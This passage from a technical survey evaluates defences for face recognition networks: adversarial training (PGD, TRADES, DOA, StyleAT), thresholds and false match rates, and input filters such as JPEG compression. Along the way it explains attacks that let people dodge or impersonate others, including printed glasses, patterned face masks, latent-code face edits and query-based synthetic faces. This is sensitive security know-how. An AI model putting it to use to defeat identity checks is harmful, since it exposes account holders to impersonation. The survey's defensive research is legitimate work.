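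TRADES and PGD training performed almost equally in RobFR. Dodging attacks needed a median change of 10.59 levels to fool the TRADES network and 10.34 to fool the PGD-trained one, and clean accuracy was 91.0% and 91.3% respectively. According to *Auto-ART*, later work found that TRADES can produce gradient masking under some settings. RobFR's TRADES network doesn't show the usual sign of masking, since the one-step attack FGSM needs a larger change (12.69) than the iterative attack BIM.

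### Adapting the method to embeddings

Both objectives come from image classification, where each image has a fixed correct answer and the attack changes a class score. Face networks that train with a margin loss are close to this case because they do have classes during training. For a photograph of person $y$, let $\theta_k$ be the angle between its embedding and the vector of person $k$. The ArcFace loss is

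$$L = -\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{k\ne y}e^{s\cos\theta_k}},$$

with a scale $s$ and a margin $m$. CosFace, a similar training method, subtracts the margin from the cosine instead and uses $s(\cos\theta_y - m)$. In both, the inner attack turns the embedding away from the person's own vector and towards the vectors of other people.

Attacks on the deployed system differ slightly from the attack used in training. The developer discards $W$ after training, and the system compares embeddings with each other, so the attacker moves an embedding towards or away from a stored template. The people involved usually had no vector in $W$. Training against the first kind of attack should still help against the second, because both defences need embeddings that turn only a little when the pixels change. But nothing in the training objective ensures this for people outside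 the training data.

The triplet loss works on embeddings directly. It takes an anchor photograph $a$, a positive $p$ of the same person and a negative $n$ of somebody else, and with $d$ for the distance between embeddings it equals

$$\max\big(d(a,p) - d(a,n) + \mu,\ 0\big),$$

where $\mu$ is a margin. Suppose the anchor is 0.7 from the positive and 0.8 from the negative, and the margin is 0.2. The loss is 0.1. An attack that moves the anchor until the distances are 0.9 and 0.6 raises the loss to 0.5, and the weight update then works to undo that movement.

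In deep metric learning, the loss for one photograph depends on which others it is grouped with. Panum, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning*, identify this as the main obstacle to adversarial training. The literal min-max objective would perturb every photograph in the data set at once, which is impractical, so they perturb only one member of each pair or triplet. This suits face verification, where the attacker controls the submitted photograph but not the stored template. They also tried adding a weighted penalty to the ordinary loss, based on how far an attack can move an embedding from its original position. This is in effect TRADES for embeddings.

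The choice of negative, the photograph of another person, also matters. If it is already far from the anchor, the loss and its gradient are both zero, so the inner attack has no direction to follow. *StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) therefore perturbs the anchor first and then picks the negative closest to it.

Training on embeddings can also be unstable. Ke points out that the target for an embedding is the position of other embeddings, which moves as the network learns and can keep training from converging. In *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*, Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025) reduce this movement by updating the class vectors on clean images only, while the rest of the network learns from both clean and attacked images. They report higher accuracy on clean images than earlier methods, with competitive robustness,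 but they tested on small pictures of objects and animals, not faces.

### What RobFR measured

The table compares RobFR's six adversarially trained face networks with three undefended ones. The $\ell_\infty$ columns show the median change needed under BIM, and the $\ell_2$ columns show the same for the Carlini–Wagner attack, both in levels on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Network | Clean accuracy on LFW | $\ell_\infty$, dodging | $\ell_\infty$, impersonation | $\ell_2$, dodging | $\ell_2$, impersonation |
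|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax-IR, undefended | 99.6% | 1.66 | 1.41 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| ArcFace-IR, undefended | 99.7% | 1.72 | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| CosFace-IR, undefended | 99.7% | 1.78 | 1.09 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| PGD training | 91.3% | 10.34 | 10.23 | 2.06 | 2.14 |
| TRADES | 91.0% | 10.59 | 10.30 | 2.38 | 2.51 |
| PGD training, SphereFace loss | 88.9% | 9.88 | 12.69 | 1.43 | 1.93 |
| PGD training, AM-Softmax loss | 85.0% | 9.88 | 10.64 | 2.00 | 2.41 |
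| PGD training, CosFace loss | 86.2% | 9.83 | 10.02 | 1.96 | 2.16 |
| PGD training, ArcFace loss | 87.7% | 9.89 | 11.42 | 1.86 | 2.35 |

PGD training raised the median change needed for dodging from 1.66 to 10.34 levels, a factor of 6.2, and the change needed for impersonation by a factor of 7.3. A shift in the match threshold cannot explain the gain, because both rose. The dodging median is above the training budget of 8 levels, so at that budget BIM fails on more than half of the pairs, while it succeeds on nearly all of them against the undefended network.

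Adversarial training raised the error rate on clean pairs from 0.4% to 8.7%, or from about 24 mistakes to about 522 on LFW's standard test of 6,000 pairs.

The gain is much smaller against $\ell_2$ attacks. The Carlini–Wagner figure for dodging rose from 0.78 to 2.06, a factor of 2.6. An $\ell_2$ attacker can change a few pixels greatly, and the network's training did not include changes of this kind. Attackers can choose which kind of change to make, so it is safer to plan with the smaller factor.

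Even the larger factor may not protect much in practice. A change of 10 levels is 4% of the full range. A person might notice it as faint noise, but in a remote identity check there may be nobody looking, and an attacker who uploads a file can use 12 levels as easily as 2. The attack takes no more computing than before. The medians are also upper limits, because BIM ran for only 20 steps. *Auto-ART* describes AutoAttack, a stronger standard combination of four attacks that other researchers ran on more than 50 defended classifiers. In most cases, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was more than 10 percentage points lower than originally reported.

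The margin losses lowered clean accuracy further without making dodging harder. The change needed for dodging rose by a factor of 5.8 with ArcFace and 5.5 with CosFace, while errors on clean images rose by factors of 41 and 46. A margin deliberately makes training harder, and attacking every image as well probably makes it too hard for the network to handle both well. Small differences between these rows mean little, since AM-Softmax and CosFace have the same formula in RobFR but their clean accuracies differ by 1.2 points.

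These comparisons are only partly like for like. The undefended networks in the table all use the IResNet50 architecture. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025), an attack study that reused RobFR's defended ArcFace and CosFace networks, reports that they use it too, so those two match their undefended versions in both loss and architecture. Yang and colleagues trained the defended networks on CASIA-WebFace, a public collection of about half a million photographs, but do not state what data the undefended ones were trained on. If the undefended networks had more data, some of the accuracy gap comes from the data rather than the defence. Yang and colleagues also do not state the architecture behind the plain PGD row, so the factor of 22 is rough.

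### At a low false match rate

Clean accuracy on LFW overstates how well these networks perform, because it is measured at the threshold that maximises accuracy rather than one that limits false matches. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* reports true match rates on LFW for four of RobFR's trained networks, at the threshold that maximises accuracy and at a false match rate of 0.1%.

| Training and loss | True match rate at the most accurate threshold | False match rate at that threshold | True match rate at 0.1% false matches |
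|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ArcFace | 84.2% | 7.2% | 38.9% |
| PGD, CosFace | 84.0% | 9.7% | 28.5% |
| TRADES, ArcFace | 59.5% | 16.6% | 12.8% |
| TRADES, CosFace | 88.5% | 8.7% | 51.9% |

At the most accurate threshold, the PGD-trained ArcFace network accepts one in 14 impostors. An impostor therefore has little need for an adversarial image, because they could try impersonating a few more people instead. When the threshold is set to accept only 0.1% of impostors, the best of the four networks rejects almost half of genuine users and the worst rejects seven in eight.

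The stricter threshold also changes what the dodging results mean. Yang and colleagues measured dodging at the threshold that maximises accuracy. At the threshold that gives 0.1% false matches, the PGD-trained ArcFace network fails to match 61% of same-person pairs even without an attack, so most people trying to dodge recognition would not need a perturbation.

Even a false match rate of 0.1% is lenient for a bank, but LFW is too small to measure rates much lower. It has 3,000 different-person pairs, so 0.1% is three pairs. Lower rates can be roughly extrapolated by assuming that the similarities of same-person pairs and of different-person pairs each follow a bell curve. For the PGD-trained ArcFace network, the two thresholds then imply a true match rate of about 11% at one false match in 100,000. The real tails may differ from a bell curve, but a network this inaccurate is clearly unusable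 for payments.

The thresholds show that part of the problem is that different people's embeddings have crowded together. Ordinary face networks in the same study reach their best accuracy at a cosine of around 0.2 (about 78°). Holding false matches to 0.1% requires a cosine of 0.590 (54°) for the PGD-trained ArcFace network and 0.918 (23°) for the TRADES-trained one. Kilany and Mahfouz likewise attribute the loss of clean accuracy in adversarially trained ArcFace and CosFace networks to distortion of the embedding space. The crowding probably occurs because placing all embeddings close together is the easiest way to stop them moving under attack, which the second term of TRADES directly rewards.

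Shapira and colleagues report a much smaller loss. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of two networks, with the threshold set for a false match rate of 1%. On 216 same-person pairs from LFW, the true match rate was 99.1% without adversarial training and 99.5% with it, which amounts to one more matched pair. On 156 pairs from another collection, one network stayed at 100% and the other matched one fewer pair than before.

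Starting from strong pre-trained networks instead of training from scratch probably helped, as did keeping a separate loss term for clean images. Their inner attack took only two PGD steps on the pixels, but its budget was 24/255, three times RobFR's, so a smaller pixel budget does not explain the result. The more lenient threshold may explain part of it, because it allows ten times as many false matches as the 0.1% in the table. They tested robustness on faces with edited features such as age or pose, so those tests do not show how large a pixel change the networks withstand. Still, the result suggests that adversarial training need not reduce accuracy as much as it did in RobFR.

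### Why faces pay more than object classes

Adversarial training seems to lower accuracy by about as many percentage points in face recognition as in general image classification. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared robust image classifiers on the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, classifiers trained for a budget of 8/255 were on average 7.9 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same architecture. In face recognition, RobFR's plain PGD network lost 8.3 points.

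A loss of accuracy matters more in face recognition than in CIFAR-10 classification because face recognition can tolerate fewer errors. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier is wrong on about 4% of pictures, so losing 8 points triples its errors. An ordinary face network is wrong on well under 1% of pairs, and its users depend on that accuracy. Each lost point also matters more on LFW, where guessing scores 50%, than on CIFAR-10, where it scores 10%.

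The loss is larger when the network must make finer distinctions. CIFAR-100's pictures are the same size as CIFAR-10's but are divided into 100 narrower classes, and the average loss there was 14.0 points for exactly matched architectures. (Bunzel's wider average of 17.5 includes stand-in architectures, and the accuracy given for the top model's stand-in appears to be a CIFAR-10 score.) To become robust at 8/255, a network must stop relying on any pattern that a change of 8 levels can create or erase. A lorry is still easy to tell from a frog without such patterns, but two women of the same age and colouring may differ mainly in faint detail round the eyes and mouth, some of which the network can no longer use.

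A CIFAR-10 classifier is tested on new pictures of the classes it was trained on, but a face recognition network must also handle people who were not in its training data. Adversarial training lowers the loss around photographs of the training identities, and both accuracy and robustness must then generalise to new people.

Robustness also depends on the number of people in the gallery. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (2022) describes attacks on undefended face networks that make a person's altered photograph match somebody else better than it matches the original. Robust accuracy fell rapidly for every network as the set of identities grew from 5,000 to a million. With more people in the gallery, the nearest wrong person is closer, so the attack has less distance to cover. Adversarial training that crowds the embeddings together shortens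 that distance further.

### Training time and cheaper attacks

Adversarial training does not slow recognition, because the finished network is the same size and runs the same way. With nine attack steps and one weight update, each training batch needs ten forward and backward passes instead of one, so training takes about ten times as long. A two-day run then takes nearly three weeks, and the developer usually needs several runs to find good settings.

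Shapira and colleagues report that training each network took four days on eight graphics cards, or 32 card-days, plus about nine card-days of preparation shared by all runs. They made eight passes through 52,269 pairs of photographs, so training took 6.6 card-seconds per pair per pass. The image generator that edits the faces probably used much of this time, so training on pixel changes alone should take considerably less time per photograph.

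Shortening the inner attack reduces the computation. With FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, each batch needs two passes instead of ten. Wong and colleagues showed in 2020 that training with this weak attack can produce robustness to much stronger ones, and Shapira and colleagues follow their example by using two PGD steps.

However, single-step training can fail suddenly, a problem researchers call catastrophic overfitting. The network's accuracy on FGSM images keeps rising while its accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero, because it has overfitted to the one perturbation that FGSM computes and other perturbations within the same budget still fool it. This is a form of gradient masking that arises from training instead of from the defence's design. A developer who tests only with FGSM will not notice it, but regular PGD tests on held-out photographs show when it has happened. Starting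 each attack from a random point in the permitted region, as Shapira and colleagues do, makes catastrophic overfitting less likely.

Results on faces suggest a milder version of the same problem. *Artificial Immune System of Secure Face Recognition Against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that, on LFW and the larger MegaFace collection, adversarially trained networks did well against FGSM but their performance varied widely under other attacks. The study proposes a rival defence, so the researchers had no particular reason to tune the adversarially trained networks well.

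### Progress since 2020

RobFR's trained networks date from 2020, and adversarial training for image classifiers has improved a lot since then. On CIFAR-10, at an attack budget of 8/255, the most robust model in Bunzel's comparison has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.3% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The classifier by Madry and colleagues had 47% robust accuracy at about the same budget. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the most robust model has 78.8% clean and 62.1% robust accuracy at half that budget, 4/255. On CIFAR-100 at 8/255, the figures are only 75.1% and 44.8%.

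These three models and the newest entries on the leaderboard all date from 2024. Work since then has mostly added to existing methods. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes an extra component that raised an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy under an ensemble of attacks by 5.0 points but modestly reduced its clean accuracy.

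Larger networks account for part of the progress. The leading CIFAR-10 model is a very deep and wide network, and the leading ImageNet model is a large transformer. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 models also used training data beyond the standard set. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024, but ordinary architectures also improved over those years, so the gain is not all due to adversarial training.

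Scaling up in this way takes much more computing, because the increases multiply. A network that needs five times the computing per photograph, trained on ten times as many photographs, needs 50 times as much computing, even before the inner attack multiplies it by ten. Developers of face networks can draw on large collections of photographs. Shapira and colleagues started with networks already trained on MS-Celeb-1M, which is far larger than CASIA-WebFace. Network size is harder to increase on phones. RobFR's smallest network has 1.2 million parameters and its IResNet50 networks have 43.6 million, and Yang and colleagues found the lightweight networks easier to attack even without any defence.

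Research on embeddings outside face recognition suggests that adversarial training reduces accuracy on clean pictures less when the perturbation budget is smaller. Panum and colleagues trained networks to retrieve pictures of the same bird species, car model or product, and measured how often a picture's nearest neighbour belonged to the same class. Under attack, ordinary networks fell from at least 59.1% to at most 4.0%. On the product pictures, an adversarially trained network kept 53.6% under attack, compared with 71.8% for an ordinary network on clean pictures, and accuracy on clean pictures was largely unaffected. The budget was 0.01 of the full pixel range, or about 2.6 levels, which is a third of RobFR's. A face network trained against changes of 2 or 3 levels might likewise stay usable at a low false match rate, but it would resist correspondingly smaller changes.

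### Unequal effects across groups

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups of people, and adversarial training can widen them in several ways. For example, a network may place one group's embeddings closer together than other groups', perhaps because the training data had few photographs of that group. If adversarial training then removes fine detail and crowds all embeddings further, people in that group will be the first to cross the match threshold and be mistaken for each other.

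A single threshold for everybody then produces different error rates for different groups. If an operator sets an overall false match rate of 0.1%, and a group that makes up a tenth of the comparisons has a rate of 0.6%, everyone else's rate is about 0.04%. Members of that group are more than 13 times as likely to match a stranger. They are also easier to impersonate, because the attacker starts closer to a match. If another group's photographs vary more from one occasion to the next, its members will be falsely rejected more often and will need smaller changes to dodge recognition.

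RobFR's single accuracy figure for LFW does not show any of this. A developer considering adversarial training needs to measure error rates and the minimum perturbation separately for each group, before and after training, at the threshold the system will use. This takes many photographs of each group when the false match rate is very low. The developer needs about a million comparisons between different people within a group to observe ten false matches at a rate of one in 100,000.

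## Does adversarial training carry over to glasses, stickers and edited faces?

The defended networks in RobFR were trained on images with every pixel value changed by up to 8 levels. An attacker may instead wear printed glasses, or submit a photograph in which software has made the face look ten years older. Adversarial training on faint pixel changes gives little protection against either. Training on adversarial patches or edited faces helps more, but mainly against attacks similar to those used in training.

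### Why a pixel budget misses these attacks

The min-max objective lowers the loss only on images within the perturbation budget. Adversarial glasses change some pixels by far more than a budget of 8 levels allows, so training does not limit how the network responds to a photograph of someone wearing them.

Suppose the glasses cover 6.5% of the image and the network is equally sensitive to every pixel. On average, an attacker can move a pixel value about 128 levels in the desired direction before it reaches 0 or 255. If the network responds linearly, moving 6.5% of the values by 128 levels has the same effect as moving all of them by 8.3, slightly more than the training budget. The true effect is probably larger, because glasses sit around the eyes, where a face network is likely to be more sensitive than at the edges of the picture. The estimate is also rough, because the response is unlikely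 to stay linear over 128 levels.

Changes of age, pose or lighting are a different problem, because a pixel budget large enough to include them would also include pictures of other people. Turning the head a few degrees moves the outline of the nose by several pixels, and pixel values along that outline may change by dozens of levels. The network cannot simply learn to ignore such changes, as it can with faint noise, because it uses the same broad shapes and shading to tell people apart.

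### Printed glasses

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues showed in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016) that a white-box attacker can fool face recognition by wearing spectacle frames printed with a computed colour pattern. They tested the frames by wearing them in front of a camera. The glasses cost 22 cents a pair, according to Nextgov's *All it Takes to Steal Your Face Is a Special Pair* (2016).

The researchers started from a published network that recognises 2,622 celebrities. Their own faces were not among them, so they trained new final layers on about 40 photographs per person, producing one classifier for 10 people and another for 143. Both correctly identified more than 96% of unaltered test photographs. Three of the researchers wore the glasses, and each avoided recognition at least 80% of the time. Success at impersonation varied more. A white man passed as the actress Milla Jovovich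 88% of the time, but a Middle Eastern man passed as the actor Clive Owen only 16% of the time.

Tests on three wearers can't establish a general success rate, but they do show that a printed pattern can still work after a camera photographs it. Both classifiers were closed-set, so a dodger only had to make another enrolled person score higher. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues later designed more glasses for dodging and impersonation in *Adversarial Generative Nets* (2018), and argued that such attacks are more dangerous than earlier work had suggested.

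### Pixel training against glasses

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested whether ordinary adversarial training stops attacks that use adversarial glasses. They trained a classifier to recognise ten people, using 300 to 500 photographs of each, and digitally added glasses that covered 6.5% of the image. Before any defence, the classifier was 98.9% accurate on unaltered photographs.

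PGD training with a budget of 8 levels worked best against the glasses, but accuracy was still below 40% under strong attacks, and clean accuracy was below 70%. With a budget of 16 levels, training made no progress. Wu and colleagues then raised the budget in stages, from 4 levels to 32. This preserved much more clean accuracy but gave far less protection against the glasses.

The staged training worked against the attack it was designed for. Under a 20-step pixel attack with a budget of 8 levels, the classifier trained up to 16 levels had 73.6% accuracy, while the undefended one had 0%. The trained classifier's weakness against glasses therefore came from the difference between the training and test attacks, as Wu and colleagues also conclude.

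### Training on adversarial rectangles

Their remedy is to train on a more suitable attack. Defence against occlusion attacks (DOA) puts an adversarial rectangle somewhere on each training photograph. With $C_\theta$ for the classifier, $\mathcal{R}$ for the set of masks that mark the possible positions of the rectangle, and $\delta$ for the pattern inside it, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{M\in\mathcal{R},\ \|\delta\|_\infty\le 127.5} L\big(C_\theta(x_i+M\delta),\, y_i\big).$$

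The inner problem now includes choosing the rectangle's position as well as its colours. Running PGD at every position would take too long, so the program first slides a plain grey rectangle across the photograph and keeps the position with the highest loss. It then runs 30 or 50 PGD steps on the colours inside.

Even this search is slow, because a rectangle of 100 by 50 pixels has 21,875 possible positions in a 224 by 224 image, and testing each one takes a pass through the network. A faster version uses the gradient to pick 30 promising positions and tests only those, but the resulting model is slightly less robust.

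DOA made the ten-person classifier much more robust to glasses than pixel training had, even though the training rectangles weren't shaped like glasses. Tong and colleagues put the improvement at 80%. DOA also remained robust to square patches covering 20% of the image, while pixel-trained classifiers did poorly once a patch covered 10%. Changing the rectangle from 100 by 50 to 70 by 70 pixels made little difference if PGD ran for enough steps. Including large local changes in training therefore seems to matter more than their shape.

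### Face masks and what the attacker knows

DOA's protection depended on what the attacker wore. In FACESEC, Tong and colleagues applied DOA to five classifiers, built on the architectures of VGGFace, FaceNet and three sizes of ArcFace and each trained to recognise 100 people. They attacked the classifiers with glasses, stickers and a patterned face mask. Cloth cannot hold a finely printed pattern, so the mask's pattern is a grid of 16 by 8 coloured cells.

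After DOA training, masks still fooled four of the five classifiers more than 70% of the time. One of these, VGGFace, kept over 70% accuracy against glasses and stickers. On the fifth classifier, FaceNet, DOA cut the success rate of masks from 100% to 24% but was much less effective against glasses and stickers. A mask covers more of the face than the rectangles used in DOA training, which could explain why the other four classifiers remained vulnerable to masks but not FaceNet's results.

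Tong and colleagues also measured which information about an undefended system helps an attacker most. An attacker without the weights has to compute the attack on a substitute network trained with whatever information is available. The table shows how often dodging succeeded against two of the classifiers.

| Target and attack | Attacker knows neither | Training data only | Architecture only | Both |
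|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, PGD at 8/255 | 83% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| FaceNet, glasses | 13% | 16% | 90% | 100% |
| FaceNet, stickers | 1% | 1% | 92% | 100% |
| FaceNet, face mask | 30% | 42% | 83% | 100% |
| Largest ArcFace, PGD at 8/255 | 81% | 78% | 86% | 96% |
| Largest ArcFace, glasses | 3% | 3% | 26% | 98% |
| Largest ArcFace, stickers | 4% | 4% | 8% | 95% |
| Largest ArcFace, face mask | 26% | 36% | 54% | 99% |

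Knowing the target's architecture helped attackers far more than knowing its training data, especially against FaceNet. Part of this effect may come from shared weights. Tong and colleagues started each classifier from a published network with the same architecture, so a substitute with the right architecture probably began with the same weights as its target. A company that adapts a public network for its product gives attackers the same advantage.

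When the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier, every attack succeeded on at least 94% of photographs across all five classifiers. When a single pattern had to fool a classifier on photographs of 20 different people, masks succeeded 56% to 91% of the time and glasses 2% to 62%, depending on the classifier. A seller could therefore design one mask for many customers, at least against these undefended systems.

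### Editing a face instead of covering it

Attackers can also use software to edit the whole face while keeping the picture realistic. Shapira and colleagues introduced one such attack, BoundStyle, and a defence, StyleAT. BoundStyle uses StyleGAN3, a network that generates a face image from a set of numbers called a latent code. Small changes to the code can make the face look older or turn the head.

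The attack first finds a latent code $l$ that reproduces the attacker's photograph and adjusts the generator $G$ to make the copy almost exact. It then looks for a small change $\delta$ to the code that lowers the similarity to the enrolled photograph $x^r$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\beta}\ \cos\big(f(G(l+\delta)),\, f(x^r)\big),$$

where $f$ includes the usual cropping and alignment. The budget $\beta$ limits the change to the latent code, so the pixels may change a great deal. The search for $\delta$ works like PGD.

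Shapira and colleagues found that the most common directions of change were ageing, different lighting and nose shape, a younger appearance, a turned head and a different facial width. The full BoundStyle attack runs for 30 steps and takes 8.3 seconds per image, compared with 79.1 seconds for DiffPrivate, an earlier attack that edits faces with a diffusion model. This speed makes BoundStyle practical for adversarial training.

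Seven undefended networks were tested on 372 same-person pairs from LFW and a collection called VGG-Face. Without an attack, every network matched at least 97% of the pairs. Under attack at a budget of 3, the networks matched an average of about 46% of the LFW pairs and 37% of the VGG-Face pairs.

These failures count as errors only if the edited picture still shows the same person. In a study with 181 participants, people recognised about 85% of unedited same-person pairs, but only 48.2% at a budget of 2 and 33.2% at a budget of 3. ResNet, one of the undefended networks, matched 70.8% of the LFW pairs at a budget of 2 and 39.5% at a budget of 3. Some of the network's rejections at the larger budgets may therefore be reasonable responses to a face that no longer looks like the same person. Shapira and colleagues treat the highest budget as a stress test rather than a realistic attack.

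### Training on edited faces

StyleAT continues the training of an existing face network with a loss in three parts:

$$L=\lambda_1 L_{\text{clean}}+\lambda_2 L_{\text{edit}}+\lambda_3 L_{\text{pixel}},\qquad \lambda_1+\lambda_2+\lambda_3=1.$$

The training loss has three parts, each a triplet loss. The clean part uses untouched photographs to preserve ordinary accuracy. In the edit part, BoundStyle alters the anchor photograph at a budget of 3. The pixel part adds a PGD perturbation to the edited photograph, because DiffPrivate works partly through pixel patterns too faint to see. Shapira and colleagues trained defended versions of two of the seven networks. ResNet used weights of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.2 for the three parts, while RepVGG needed 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1.

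To save time, BoundStyle runs for only three steps during training. At a budget of 3, three steps reduce the undefended ResNet's accuracy on LFW to 51.2%, while the full 30 steps reduce it to 39.5%. The defended network therefore has to resist a stronger attack than any it trained on.

The table shows the share of same-person pairs that ResNet still matched when the attacker knew both the network and the defence.

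| Photographs and defence | No attack | Budget 1 | Budget 1.5 | Budget 2 | Budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW, undefended | 99.1% | 93.5% | 83.8% | 70.8% | 39.5% |
| LFW, DOA | 99.1% | 94.9% | 80.6% | 69.4% | 35.4% |
| LFW, StyleAT | 99.5% | 97.7% | 91.7% | 84.3% | 50.7% |
| VGG-Face, undefended | 100.0% | 84.0% | 72.4% | 59.6% | 34.6% |
| VGG-Face, DOA | 99.4% | 82.7% | 69.9% | 55.8% | 28.9% |
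| VGG-Face, StyleAT | 100.0% | 88.5% | 81.4% | 65.4% | 35.3% |

On LFW, StyleAT roughly halved the attack's success rate at a budget of 2, from 29.2% to 15.7%, without reducing clean accuracy. It raised RepVGG's accuracy under attack by similar amounts, from 69.4% to 84.7% at a budget of 2 and from 40.5% to 54.3% at a budget of 3. DOA, which trains on patches, was usually worse than no defence, so its training did not carry over to edited faces.

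The benefit is much less certain on VGG-Face. At a budget of 3, the gain from 34.6% to 35.3% amounts to one pair out of 156, and the confidence intervals for the defended and undefended networks overlap at every budget. The LFW gains are probably real, but their size is uncertain. Treating the two ResNet results as independent samples gives a 95% range for the gain of roughly 6 to 21 percentage points at a budget of 2 and 2 to 21 points at a budget of 3.

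StyleAT also helped against DiffPrivate, an attack not used in training. At DiffPrivate's highest budget, ResNet's accuracy on LFW rose from 33.8% to 47.2%. Most of this gain came from the pixel part of the loss, since a version trained without it reached only 38.0%. Against BoundStyle, removing the pixel part raised or lowered accuracy by only about one point. This small change is the most direct evidence that robustness to faint pixel changes adds little robustness to changes of age or pose, although Shapira and colleagues did not train a network on pixel changes alone.

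These tests used a threshold that allowed a false match rate of 1%, which is far too high for a bank. The accuracies in the table would fall at a stricter threshold. The tests also covered only dodging. Training a network to accept an older or differently lit face as the same person could make impersonation easier, so a developer would need to check this before using StyleAT.

Shapira and colleagues assume the attacker submits a file, as in a remote identity check, and leave out worn accessories and rephotographed pictures. Someone could imitate some of the edits with make-up or by turning their head, but probably less precisely than the generator can.

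Training takes a lot of computation. Preparing 52,269 pairs took nine card-days, and training each network on them took another 32. Finding good settings also required several training runs. At the same rate, a million pairs would take about 170 card-days to prepare and 610 to train each network on.

### Synthetic faces made without a gradient

BoundStyle needs gradients from the target network, but the attack in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* does not. It produces a new face, perhaps of a different sex, that the target system accepts as the victim's. The attacker needs their own face network and an inverse model, which turns an embedding back into a picture.

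The attacker prepares 100 faces that share a trait, such as being female, and uses the target system to score how similar each face is to the victim's photograph and to the other faces. These scores determine how to combine the attacker's own embeddings of the 100 faces into one new embedding, which the inverse model turns into a picture. The attack is non-adaptive because the attacker can choose every comparison in advance.

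A result from geometry explains why 100 faces can be enough. Suppose embeddings have $d$ numbers and the prepared faces span $k$ independent directions. If a victim's embedding points in a random direction, its closest match within that span has an expected squared cosine of $k/d$. To exceed a threshold $\tau$, the attacker therefore needs roughly

$$k \ge d\,\tau^2.$$

With 512 numbers and a threshold of 0.24, which is typical of ordinary networks, about 30 faces suffice.

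The researchers tried the attack on four of RobFR's adversarially trained networks, with thresholds set for a false match rate of 0.1%, and it never succeeded. It did succeed against a different defended network, by Paik and colleagues, 76% to 91% of the time, depending on the chosen trait. That network has proven robustness to small pixel changes, but the proof covers only small changes to an existing photograph, so this result does not contradict it.

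The thresholds probably explain much of the difference. Paik and colleagues' network had a threshold of 0.231, close to that of ordinary networks, while the adversarially trained networks had thresholds from 0.484 to 0.918. Even the lowest of these would require about 120 faces by the formula above, which is only a rough guide for networks with crowded embeddings. The researchers suggest that similarity scores from the adversarially trained networks differ so much from those of the attacker's own network that they mislead the attack.

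The results of a version without queries, which relies entirely on the attacker's own network, support this explanation. It does slightly better than the version with queries against the adversarially trained networks, succeeding up to 12% of the time at the same thresholds, but much worse against Paik and colleagues' network.

The adversarially trained networks showed this resistance at strict thresholds, where they also reject many genuine users. At the thresholds that maximise accuracy, the version of the attack without queries succeeded between 4% and 83% of the time, depending on the network and the trait.

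None of these tests used the defended networks' weights. An attacker with those weights could train an inverse model for the defended network itself, instead of relying on its scores being similar to another network's. The white-box version of the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time for every trait against an ordinary network.

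## Do randomness and image cleaning at inference time help?

Adversarial training takes days or weeks, and developers must repeat it for every new network. Defences that need less computation leave the network's weights unchanged and alter each image just before recognition. The system can remove fine detail that might contain a perturbation, or change the image at random so that the attacker cannot predict what the network will receive. Both approaches often work well against a grey-box attacker, who does not know about them. Against a white-box attacker, simple filters such as JPEG compression add almost no protection, and randomness moderately increases the computation needed for the attack.

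### Rounding colours and compressing the image

Bit-depth reduction stores each colour value with fewer bits. To keep $b$ bits of a value $v$ between 0 and 255, the system computes

$$v' = \frac{255}{2^b-1}\,\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{(2^b-1)\,v}{255}\right).$$

With four bits, only 16 pixel values remain, spaced 17 levels apart. Every value from 94 to 110 becomes 102. The filter should help because it removes changes within that range, such as an attacker raising a value from 100 to 105.

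Rounding removes some changes but enlarges the rest. Raising 110 to 111 moves the rounded value from 102 to 119, so a change of one level becomes a change of 17. If pixel values are evenly spread, raising them all by one level pushes about one in 17 across a rounding boundary, so the average change after rounding is still one level. On average, the filter therefore does not help a network that responds linearly.

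An attacker who knows where the boundaries are can even benefit from the filter. If they change only the one value in 17 that sits next to a boundary in the useful direction, the total effect is the same as changing every value by one level, but the perturbation's $\ell_2$ size is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{17}$, or about 4.

JPEG compression describes each block of 8 by 8 pixels as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard, and rounds the strength of each one. The rounding is coarsest for the finest patterns, many of which drop to zero. Adversarial perturbations tend to contain a lot of fine detail, so compression should remove much of them. A lower quality setting rounds more coarsely. Zhang (2021) points out in *Countering Adversarial Examples Combining Input Transformation and Noisy Training* that this also destroys features the network needs on untampered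 images. An attacker who expects compression can put the perturbation into coarser patterns that survive it.

A third filter, median smoothing, replaces each pixel value with the median of its neighbours, which removes isolated changes. *Security Evaluation of CNN-based Authentication System under Adversarial Attack* (Mahmoudifar, 2026) compared all three filters, along with blurring, on a face verification system built from a public network. The attacks were FGSM and PGD, with budgets of up to 0.01 of the pixel range, or about 2.6 levels. JPEG at quality 50 gave the best balance of robustness and clean accuracy, though median smoothing kept slightly more clean accuracy. The protection was only partial, and Mahmoudifar warns that a test can overestimate it when the attack ignores the filter.

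### Random resizing and padding

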